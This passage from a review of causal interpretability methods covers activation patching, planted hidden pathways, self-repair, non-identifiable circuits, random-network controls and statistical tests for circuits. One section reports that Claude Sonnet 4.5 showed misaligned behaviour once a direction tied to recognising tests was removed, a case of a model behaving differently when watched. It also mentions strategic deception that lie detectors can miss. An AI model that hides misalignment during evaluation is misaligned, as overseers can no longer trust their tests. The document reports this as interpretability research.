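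Wu and colleagues object that the first check would reject even h₃ in the small network, because the output rises only to 1.8 once the disconnected part is removed. Their calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5, but then the misleading direction passes too. With only one output, every direction becomes the same after the disconnected part is removed, so the small network cannot show whether the check works. In a real MLP, swapping the whole component is easier to interpret, although it would also show no effect if two meaningful parts cancelled out.

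### Internal states that never occur in normal use

In the small network, h₁ and h₃ are always equal, so even the correct swap produces (1, 0, 5), a state that no input can produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that such states are almost unavoidable when researchers swap individual neurons. Suppose the states that inputs can produce in two neurons fill a disc of radius r around zero. The disc includes (r, 0) and (0, r), but combining the first value of (r, 0) with the second value of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc.

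The general proof establishes what shape the set of natural states must have if no swap can leave it. Swaps can build any combination of values that the neurons take separately in natural states. The process starts from a natural state with the right first value, copies in the second value from a natural state that has it, and continues through the remaining neurons. If no swap leaves the set, the result must also be natural, so the set must contain every such combination. If the set is also convex, meaning that it has no holes or dents, it must be a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes. With any other convex shape, some swaps will leave the set, so a researcher who tries every swap will produce some unnatural states.

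Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless when it doesn't affect later computation, as with the mismatch between h₁ and h₃. They call it pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, as the swap along v did. Whether a departure is harmless or pernicious depends on the claim being tested. The swap along v is good evidence that a tester can control the output this way, but not that the network normally controls it this way.

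Simpler interventions can have the same problem. In another of their examples, a network answers "A" when a score is positive and "B" otherwise. The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). A later neuron computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄),

which is zero for all four. A researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B state and gets (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The later neuron's activation rises to 0.5, and the answer changes to A only because of it.

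Moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of the two A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), removes the spurious success. But this correction can be too strict. Adding the same difference to the second B state changes the answer through a neuron that A states do activate, yet the correction removes that success too.

A departure can also go undetected until the context changes. When Grant and colleagues extended this network, the altered state produced the intended answer until a separate context value passed 0.75. The network then gave a third answer that it would not normally give at that value. A tester who had tried only lower values would have judged the intervention safe.

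To keep altered states closer to natural ones, they add a term to the training of DAS. If a swap should produce a state with the colour red in second place, they average the natural activations from inputs with red in second place. With c for this average and ĥ for the activation after the swap, the counterfactual latent loss is

½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c).

The loss is lowest when ĥ is close to c and points in the same direction. In a language model with 7 billion weights, adding a small amount of this loss brought altered states closer to natural ones without lowering DAS's accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the loss, used alone, reduced the distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways.

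### Testing detectors on planted pathways

Nobody knows which successful swaps in an ordinary model are spurious, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a fixed direction, and b is higher than u·x on every benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore zero on all those prompts and does not affect the model's answers, but an intervention can push u·x above b. After each successful intervention, Liu and Chen compared the answer with the one the model gave when the planted units were off. If the predicted answer disappeared, the success had depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she".

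Three kinds of planted pathway push individual neurons outside their natural range. A fourth, the in-range kind, spreads its signal over 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only their combination is unusual. The table shows how well detectors separated spurious successes from genuine ones. A score is the probability that the detector ranks a random spurious success above a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. The ranges in the table cover all models and tasks.

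| Detector | Out-of-range pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance, which allows for natural variation | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Effect of the activation's unnatural part, from Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Unusualness of later activations | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
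| Moving later activations towards natural ones, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations was often worse than guessing at separating spurious successes from genuine ones, because the spurious ones tended to be closer to natural states. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

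Their clamping test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, records each later MLP neuron's range on natural runs with the same answer, then repeats the intervention while holding every neuron within its range. The more this reduces the logit difference, the more the answer depended on activity outside those ranges. The high scores on out-of-range pathways partly follow from the test's design, because clamping some of these pathways nearly switches them off. The in-range pathways are a fairer test, and no detector was reliable on them. For "he" and "she" in Qwen2.5-7B, the best score was 0.55.

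DAS was especially prone to using the planted pathways. When it trained with them present on the "he" and "she" task, 81 to 100 percent of its successes depended mainly on the out-of-range kinds of pathway. In GPT-2 small, penalising unnatural later activations during training cut this share from nearly all to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent.

Tests on planted pathways cannot show how common hidden pathways are in ordinary models. When Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successes from standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range activity. The exception was a version of DAS that they prevented from using the most obvious directions. When they excluded the main direction of variation in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of this version's 154 successes on "is" and "are" looked suspicious, although nobody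 can confirm that they were spurious.

At least one software package, *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), already includes a simpler check. The package provides patching tools for reward models, which score answers during chatbot training. It flags activations with a large Mahalanobis distance and labels them pernicious if the patch also has a large effect. Liu and Chen's results give little reason to trust this rule, and a patch that uses the model's real mechanism should have a large effect too.

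A tester can instead repeat a successful intervention with later neurons clamped, then run the same check on a copy of the model with planted pathways to learn what the check misses. At the threshold used for unmodified models, the check caught 80 to 94 percent of spurious successes from out-of-range pathways in Liu and Chen's models, but at most 2.6 percent of those from in-range pathways.

### Other components can compensate for an ablation

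When a researcher removes the name movers, the backup name movers take over, which is an example of self-repair. According to Makelov and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023 that such backup behaviour can make patching miss important components in large language models.

Suppose a head normally adds 3 to the logit difference. When a tester removes it, a later head adds 2 more than before, so the logit difference falls by only 1. That is the correct effect of removing the head, but it understates what the head contributes in normal use.

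Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured this in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts. They replaced a head's activation with the one from a corrupted prompt and recorded the fall in the logit difference as the head's effect, first with the name movers intact and then with them ablated. A negative effect means that the head's original activation made the model favor the right answer less.

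| Head | Label from Wang and colleagues | Effect with name movers intact | Effect with name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, head 2 | Backup name mover | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Layer 11, head 2 | Backup name mover | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | 0.27 |

Two of these heads switch from harming the right answer to supporting it. Three other heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. They seem to work alongside the name movers, so the label "backup" covers heads that behave quite differently.

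Compensation may also affect reward models. Nadaf compared each component's direct contribution to the score with the effect of patching it. The two rankings had an average correlation of −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in another, so a large direct contribution did not indicate a large patching effect. Nadaf suggests that redundant pathways compensate for the change, but a component's ordinary influence on later layers could also explain the mismatch.

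A tester can look for compensation by ablating a component twice, once letting later components recompute and once holding them at their original values. In the example with the two heads, the logit difference falls by 1 in the first run and by 3 in the second. Holding later components fixed also blocks the ablated component's normal influence on them, so equal results do not rule out compensation. The tester should also ablate the suspected backups, once with the original component intact and once with it ablated. If ablating the backups has a larger effect when the original component is also ablated, they were compensating for it.

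### Interactions between components

In the first section's worked example, inserting M's new value raised the output by 2, but undoing M's change lowered it by 4. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the same holds for activation patching in transformers:

effect of removing an activation = effect of restoring it + interaction.

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Transformers are prone to interactions because the residual stream carries information past every component, and later layers combine that information non-linearly with the component's output.

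Restoring a component and removing it can give very different estimates of its importance. In GPT-2 small, restoring one name mover, head 9 in layer 9, raised the logit difference by 2.58, but removing it lowered the difference by only 0.29, an interaction of −2.28. This head ranks first of 144 by restoration and twelfth by removal. Restoration can also understate a head's importance. Nine heads help to detect that a name has occurred twice, but the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, so restoring them has little effect. All nine are among the top 26 heads by removal, but only one is by restoration.

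How far the two rankings agree depends on the prompts. In GPT-2 small, their correlation was 0.996 when the corrupted prompt changed one noun from singular to plural, 0.919 when it exchanged John and Mary, and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this with the formula

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B.

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H measures the average curvature of the later computation. Similar prompts make both changes small, and H is zero if the later computation is linear. But choosing similar prompts to avoid interactions can hide part of the mechanism. When the researchers exchanged only the names, both prompts contained a repeated name, and all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26.

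Interactions between groups of heads also affect circuit scores. Ablating the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7, because ablating the other 118 heads raises the logit difference by 1.1 once the circuit is gone. Ablating those same heads with the circuit intact lowers it by 1.4. A faithfulness test would not reveal this reversal because it ablates only the heads outside the circuit. Tests on compiled transformers may also miss such problems, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 compiled programs.

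Dividing a total effect among several mediators is harder still, because one mediator may influence another. Interventional indirect effects, which come from medical and economic statistics, do not require the researcher to know the order of influence. The researcher sets one mediator to a value it could plausibly have had under the other condition and holds the other mediators fixed. Repeating this for each mediator gives

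total effect = direct effect + IE₁ + IE₂ + … + remainder,

where IE₁ is the indirect effect through the first mediator. Take an output of 3M₁ + 2M₂ + 4M₁M₂, with both mediators moving from 0 to 1. The total effect is 9, of which M₁ alone accounts for 3 and M₂ alone for 2. The remaining 4 appears only when both move, so it belongs to neither.

In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) use these effects to train a network as well as to evaluate it. They attach new layers to a frozen model so that information can reach the new output only through named concepts, such as "climb" and "dive" for an aircraft controller. The direct effect is therefore zero. Each concept is a vector whose length shows whether the concept is present and whose direction shows how. A second model learns each concept's typical values when it is present or absent, and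 supplies the replacement values.

Training then adds three main requirements:

- Replacing an absent concept with a version that is present should not change the output.
- The separate contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the expert's output.
- The contributions of all concepts should add up to their joint effect, leaving no remainder.

The first requirement is hard to reconcile with the third. If contributions added up for every combination of concepts, switching on an absent concept would normally change the output. Rountree and colleagues apply the third requirement only to combinations that occur in the training data, so a tester cannot assume that effects add up for other combinations.

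A tester can measure an interaction in an existing model with four runs: the clean prompt, the corrupted prompt, and each prompt again with the component's activation taken from the other. For several components, the tester changes each one separately and then all of them together. If the joint effect differs much from the sum of the separate effects, an engineer cannot use the separate effects to predict the result of changing the components together, and the tester should report the joint effect as well.

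## 2025 and 2026: when several causal explanations fit the same network

Even interventions that avoid hidden pathways can leave more than one explanation standing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal case. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is

Y = A or B.

The output therefore always equals X. Suppose a researcher tests a circuit in the usual way, by setting everything outside it to zero. The circuit containing only A gives the right output on both inputs, and so do the circuit containing only B and the circuit containing both A and B.

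| Experiment | Network's output | Prediction from A alone | Prediction from B alone | Prediction from A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, with A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, with B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary runs in the top two rows fit more than one of these circuits, so the explanation is not identifiable from them alone. Choosing the smallest circuit does not solve this, because A alone and B alone are equally small. It would also exclude the circuit with both parts, the only one that matches every row. Adding the interventions in the bottom two rows makes the explanation identifiable.

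Testing more kinds of intervention can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. But in a trained network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish between the possible explanations, and a redundant pathway may operate only in some contexts.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could try nearly every explanation. They trained their main example, a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true. An algorithm can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and the two versions have different intermediate results.

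The researchers ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that might hold the intermediate results. Both algorithms reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy. After leaving out mappings contained in others, the researchers found a total of 159 perfect mappings from the two algorithms to the network. Swapping activations is enough to resolve the case of A and B, but here it did not even show which algorithm the network follows.

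As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates.

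The totals depend on what counts as a separate explanation. Two circuits that differ by one spare connection count as two, so the 85 circuits may not be 85 different ways of computing XOR. The difference between the two algorithms is harder to attribute to the counting method, because they describe different intermediate computations in the network.

Méloux and colleagues could not enumerate explanations in a large network, but they examined the last layers of one that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, it can be combined with each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209. The researchers acknowledge that such networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

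### Competing circuits in language models

In GPT-2, too, different circuits can account for the same behavior. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for a circuit that could choose the right name in sentences about John and Mary with every other edge set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, about the overlap expected by chance. Both preferred the right name in every test sentence.

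The researchers then found 20 circuits for this task, and also one with only three edges. When they excluded any one of these three edges, the search still found another good circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms support the task at the same time in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation.

The evidence for that conclusion has two weaknesses. The search trains its selection of edges to do the task with the rest of the model switched off, which never happens in normal use, so it may assemble a circuit that works alone but contributes little to the intact model. Perfect accuracy is also a lenient standard, because the right name only has to score higher than the wrong one. Still, the experiment shows that more than one circuit can pass these tests.

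Some of the variety among explanations may be harmless. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that searches on varied inputs in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights returned circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable in function.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines smaller groups of neurons exhaustively. Yavuz started from a demonstration by Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. In three small language models, Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone.

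This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "France", in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results. Even if a group of neurons can change an answer, the model may not need that particular group.

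### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this experiment. In the paper, researchers gave 300 film-review sentences to a copy of BERT with random weights, which could not have learned anything about film reviews. Some patterns in the model's activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the weak correlations, but the probe's result would still not be evidence of learning, because random layers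 also pass on information about the words in a sentence.

The proposed remedy is to test each finding against an explicit alternative. With a random network as the alternative, the procedure is:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as probe accuracy or circuit faithfulness, and calculate it for the trained network.
2. Make B copies of the network with random weights.
3. Apply the whole method to each copy, including any search or training, and calculate the same score.
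4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network, and calculate p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 copies match or beat the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If the trained network were no different from the random copies, p would be 0.05 or less at most 5 percent of the time. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21.

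Comparing the trained BERT with 100 random copies changed the interpretation of several probing results. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained network, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the words themselves.

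A different control can measure what the later layers add. In a test of whether Pythia-160m represents where places are on a map, the researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomised the rest of the model. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent, while trained layers raised it slightly. The model learns something about geography beyond its embeddings, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

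A random network can be too easy a comparison for causal experiments because it usually cannot do the task at all. Another of Yavuz's experiments shows why a more specific comparison is useful. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' effects were close to additive, and setting the same neurons to zero reduced the preference by 24 percent on ten new questions.

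When Yavuz replaced these neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, almost nothing changed, which suggests that the neurons do not store facts about capitals. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model needed for its answers. The comparison with random neurons could not distinguish the loss of this signal from the loss of stored facts.

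A random-network control also cannot distinguish between A and B in the first example, because both circuits work in the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such controls "a low bar" for this reason. When several explanations fit the evidence, it recommends reporting all of them, along with the uncertainty from sampling.

### Pearl's ladder and the wording of claims

Joshi and colleagues address the same problem by asking what kind of claim each experiment can support. They apply the three rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation to a chatbot's refusals.

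| Rung | Question | Claim that an answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal can be read from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied with a harmful request, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal in this run |

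Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one, and even evidence from the same rung as the claim is not always enough. For example, changing a layer may reliably cause refusals on the tested prompts, but the network may also be able to produce refusals in ways that don't depend on that layer.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. They ranked the wording by strength, with "correlates with" on the bottom rung, "mediates" on the middle one, and "encodes" and "the circuit" on the top one. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 44 to 63 percent) could be read as stronger than their evidence. The wording was one rung too high in 76 claims and two rungs too high in 23, as when a paper used a probe and reported that the model "encodes" something.

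These figures depend heavily on how one interprets ordinary phrases. For example, "the circuit" may mean only the circuit that the paper just described. When Joshi and colleagues accepted 12 claims whose gap came entirely from such conventions, the share fell to 47 percent. They also coded hedged claims, such as "may encode", as unhedged.

A language model made the original ratings, and seven language models then repeated them from the same instructions. Their agreement on the size of the gap was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they may share biases from similar training data. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found no errors in 84 percent of them. The sample was not designed to represent the whole field. Joshi and colleagues say the result measures how easily readers could misunderstand the papers, and they warn against using it to judge whether the findings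 are reliable.

### Whether necessity needs counterfactual evidence

According to Joshi and colleagues, activation patching can show that changing a component is enough to change the output, but it cannot show that the component is necessary. Necessity is a counterfactual claim, that on this particular input the output would have been different without the component. Pearl's recipe for answering such questions has three steps:

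1. Use what happened to work out the background conditions of the case.
2. Change the variable in question.
3. Calculate what would have happened under the same background conditions.

Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching does only the second step, because it has no causal model to specify what to hold fixed. In a deterministic network, however, the background conditions are the input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that the input fully determines every variable inside such a network.

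A tester who reruns the same input with a component ablated therefore carries out all three of Pearl's steps. In the network with A and B, suppose X is 1. Setting A to 0 leaves the output at 1, so A is not necessary. Setting both to 0 changes the output, so the network needs at least one of them. These are counterfactual facts about a single case, and the tester can measure them without further assumptions. *The Tangled Web They Weave* also carries out Pearl's steps, by changing the input and letting the unchanged network recompute.

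This affects the pilot study, because most of the one-rung gaps came from interventions described in counterfactual language. If a rerun counts as counterfactual evidence, some of those claims are on the right rung. Many would still be too strong, because "encodes" suggests a particular meaning and "the circuit" suggests a unique mechanism, and a rerun establishes neither.

Chatbots usually choose words at random, so a tester who reruns one must reuse the same random numbers. Even then, rounding can make the results vary. When Yavuz repeated interventions with a different number of prompts processed together and without stored intermediate results, the largest shift in the measured effects was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model. A smaller effect on a single prompt might only be rounding error. As with any ablation, the result also holds only for the chosen input and replacement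 value.

### Judging methods by what they achieve

An engineer might ask whether it matters which explanation is right if the intervention works. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues (December 2025), argues that partial understanding is often enough. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and was disappointed with the progress. It now starts with a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then chooses a proxy task that can measure progress towards that goal on current models. It tries the simplest methods first and uses complicated ones only when the simpler ones fail.

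One of its examples is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 percent of cases. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood only part of what was happening inside the model. The DeepMind team acknowledges that it is hard to verify whether such a change comes from reduced awareness of testing or from a side effect of the intervention.

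The team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024, also shaped its view. Researchers could measure how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but it was unclear what a lower error was good for. They learned more by testing whether probes built on autoencoder features worked better on unfamiliar data. The team had expected that they would, but for the most part they did not.

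Researchers who take the pragmatic position can still use explanations, and they can test an explanation by using it to predict the result of an intervention. For instance, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. The team also warns against relying too much on one proxy task. A lie detector might do well on a benchmark by catching only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" but miss strategic deception.

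Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. Google DeepMind took the autoencoder result as a reason to invest less in the method, but Joshi and colleagues interpret it as showing that the training data did not determine which features would generalise. They say an analysis of identifiability could have predicted this.

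Both sides want tests on new kinds of data, but they differ on what best predicts the results. Suppose two interventions suppress a model's awareness of testing equally well on several proxy tasks, but only one comes with evidence against rival explanations. Joshi and colleagues' argument implies that the intervention with this evidence should work better on new prompts. The pragmatic position implies that performance on varied tasks may be just as good a guide, and that the extra evidence is worth gathering only if it leads to better results. Neither paper reports such a comparison.

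The existing evidence gives each side some support. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits on different variants of the same task and then exchanged them. Both circuits worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs, so success on one set of prompts does not reliably predict success on another. But the neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment affected new questions almost as much as the original ones, even though the obvious explanation of their role was wrong. An intervention's transfer to new questions therefore does not prove that the explanation for it is correct.

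For many purposes, a tester may not need to single out one explanation if all the remaining ones predict the same behaviour. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure. The procedure starts with a list of candidate explanations, runs an intervention for which they predict different results, and discards those that predicted the wrong one. It repeats this until no permitted intervention can separate the rest.

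They tried it on networks that classify images of coloured digits, where colour and shape gave the same information. The networks made no errors on new images of this kind, but after edits to a single digit, their outputs disagreed with the digits' shapes 26 percent of the time. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to determine how a network would respond to every permitted edit.

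This guarantee holds only if the true explanation is on the original list. In some further tests, a network bypassed a part that every candidate relied on, and the procedure could then give a wrong guarantee without warning. Twenty additional interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69 percent of these failures. Testers who work from a list of candidates should therefore also run some interventions chosen independently of the list.

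## 2024 to 2026: putting confidence intervals on causal effects

Most of the tests described so far ran on a sample of inputs, and a different sample could have given a different result. Researchers who publish a circuit seldom report how large that difference might be. They also often give no reference point, such as the score of a random circuit, so readers cannot tell whether a score of 0.8 is good.

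### Testing published circuits against null hypotheses

A null hypothesis is a claim that a statistical test rejects only if the data would be very unlikely were the claim true. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three properties of an ideal circuit into null hypotheses:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit has a 40 to 60 percent chance of scoring higher than the full model.
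- Independence: after the researcher removes the circuit, the score of the remaining network is statistically independent of the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit changes its score more than removing an edge it doesn't need.

Testing minimality requires examples of unnecessary edges. To get them, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded the change in score. They did this at least 1,000 times for each circuit. They counted an edge of the circuit as necessary unless the test rejected the hypothesis that removing it changed the score more than 90 percent of these removals did.

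| Circuit's task | Inputs on which the circuit beat the model (%) | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks in compiled transformers | – | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating an earlier sequence, two-layer transformer | 3 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Choosing the right name, GPT-2 small | 24 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Giving a later year, GPT-2 small | 7 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
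| Naming the next argument of a Python function, four-layer transformer | 10 | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

In the compiled transformers, the circuit and the model always had the same score, so there was nothing to test for equivalence. The Python result is unclear. The main results list the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges mattered significantly more than the unnecessary ones.

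A circuit passes one of these tests if the data do not contradict the null hypothesis, so passing is easier with little data. For example, a circuit that beats the model on 3 of 10 inputs passes the equivalence test with a p-value of 0.44, but one that beats the model on 30 of 100 inputs fails with a p-value of 0.025. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also does not account for the size of differences. A circuit that is slightly worse than the model on every input fails, but one that is far worse on half of the inputs and slightly better on the rest passes.

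Shi and colleagues also devised two tests that a circuit passes only if there is enough data to show that it beats random circuits. The circuits for names and years were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90 percent the size of the whole model. Removing any of the four circuits in trained models did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

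Damage from removal, however, was a poor measure of a circuit's quality. For names and years, replacing the circuit's activations with corrupted ones did more damage than replacing those of the entire model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found the same pattern, with more damage from ablating 26 heads than from ablating all 144. The pattern disappeared when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead. They could also remove about 20 percent of the edges from the circuit for names, and about half from the one for years, without making either less faithful. The published circuits are therefore far from random, but some are larger than necessary.

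### Variation between inputs and uncertainty about the average

Shi and colleagues took each circuit as given, while Méloux and colleagues studied the measurements researchers use to build circuits. They used the exact effects in GPT-2 small mentioned in the first section. Across inputs, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. For estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), the gradient method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

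These ratios describe how much the inputs differ from one another. The uncertainty about the average effect is much smaller, because it shrinks as the number of inputs, n, grows:

standard error = standard deviation / √n.

If the standard deviation is 0.5 times the mean, 100 independent inputs give a standard error of 0.5/10, or 5 percent of the mean, and 2,500 inputs give 1 percent. Even with a ratio of 1, the standard error is only 10 percent with 100 inputs. Variation between inputs therefore doesn't by itself prevent a tester from estimating the average precisely, although Méloux and colleagues conclude that the noise in EAP scores makes it hard to identify a stable circuit from a finite sample.

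The standard error formula assumes independent inputs, and prompts made from a few templates may not be independent. If the effect varies only between templates, 100 prompts made from five templates give no more information than five independent prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error is then 0.5/√5 times the mean, or about 22 percent of it.

Some variation reflects real differences in how the model handles different inputs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt about two people, such as John and Mary. The circuits fell into two clusters depending on which name came first, so an average over both kinds of prompt may not describe either kind, even if the average is precise.

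Using more inputs also does not correct a biased method. According to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), the gradient method's error for a component is consistent across prompts of the same task. If a component's true effect is 10 and the method gives 7 on average, a tester with 10,000 prompts will get a very narrow confidence interval around 7. The paper's remedy is to measure a few well-chosen components exactly and use the gradient method's errors on them to correct its estimates for the rest.

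### The bootstrap and the overlap between circuits

To see how a finished circuit depends on the sample, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, a standard way to imitate the collection of new data:

1. From a dataset of N inputs, draw N inputs at random, returning each one before the next draw. Some inputs appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Run the entire circuit search on this new dataset.
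3. Repeat both steps 100 times.
4. For each pair of circuits, divide the number of edges they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. This is the Jaccard index.

Two circuits of 10 edges each that share 9 have a Jaccard index of 9/11, or 0.82. If they share 8, the index is 8/12, or 0.67.

Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits with EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 with 1 billion weights. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets from the same generators. They did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, so the table's last column averages only the five model–task combinations that all three experiments share.

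| What changed | Mean overlap, all combinations | Mean overlap, shared combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Wording of the prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

They suggest that individual edges depend on the sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because an average over the same number of inputs should differ about as much between two new datasets as between two bootstrap samples. The experiments therefore probably differed in some other way. The circuits' accuracy also suggests another difference. On the sentences about names, bootstrap circuits in the Llama models gave a different answer from the full model on 66 to 69 percent of inputs, compared with 15 to 22 percent for circuits from new datasets.

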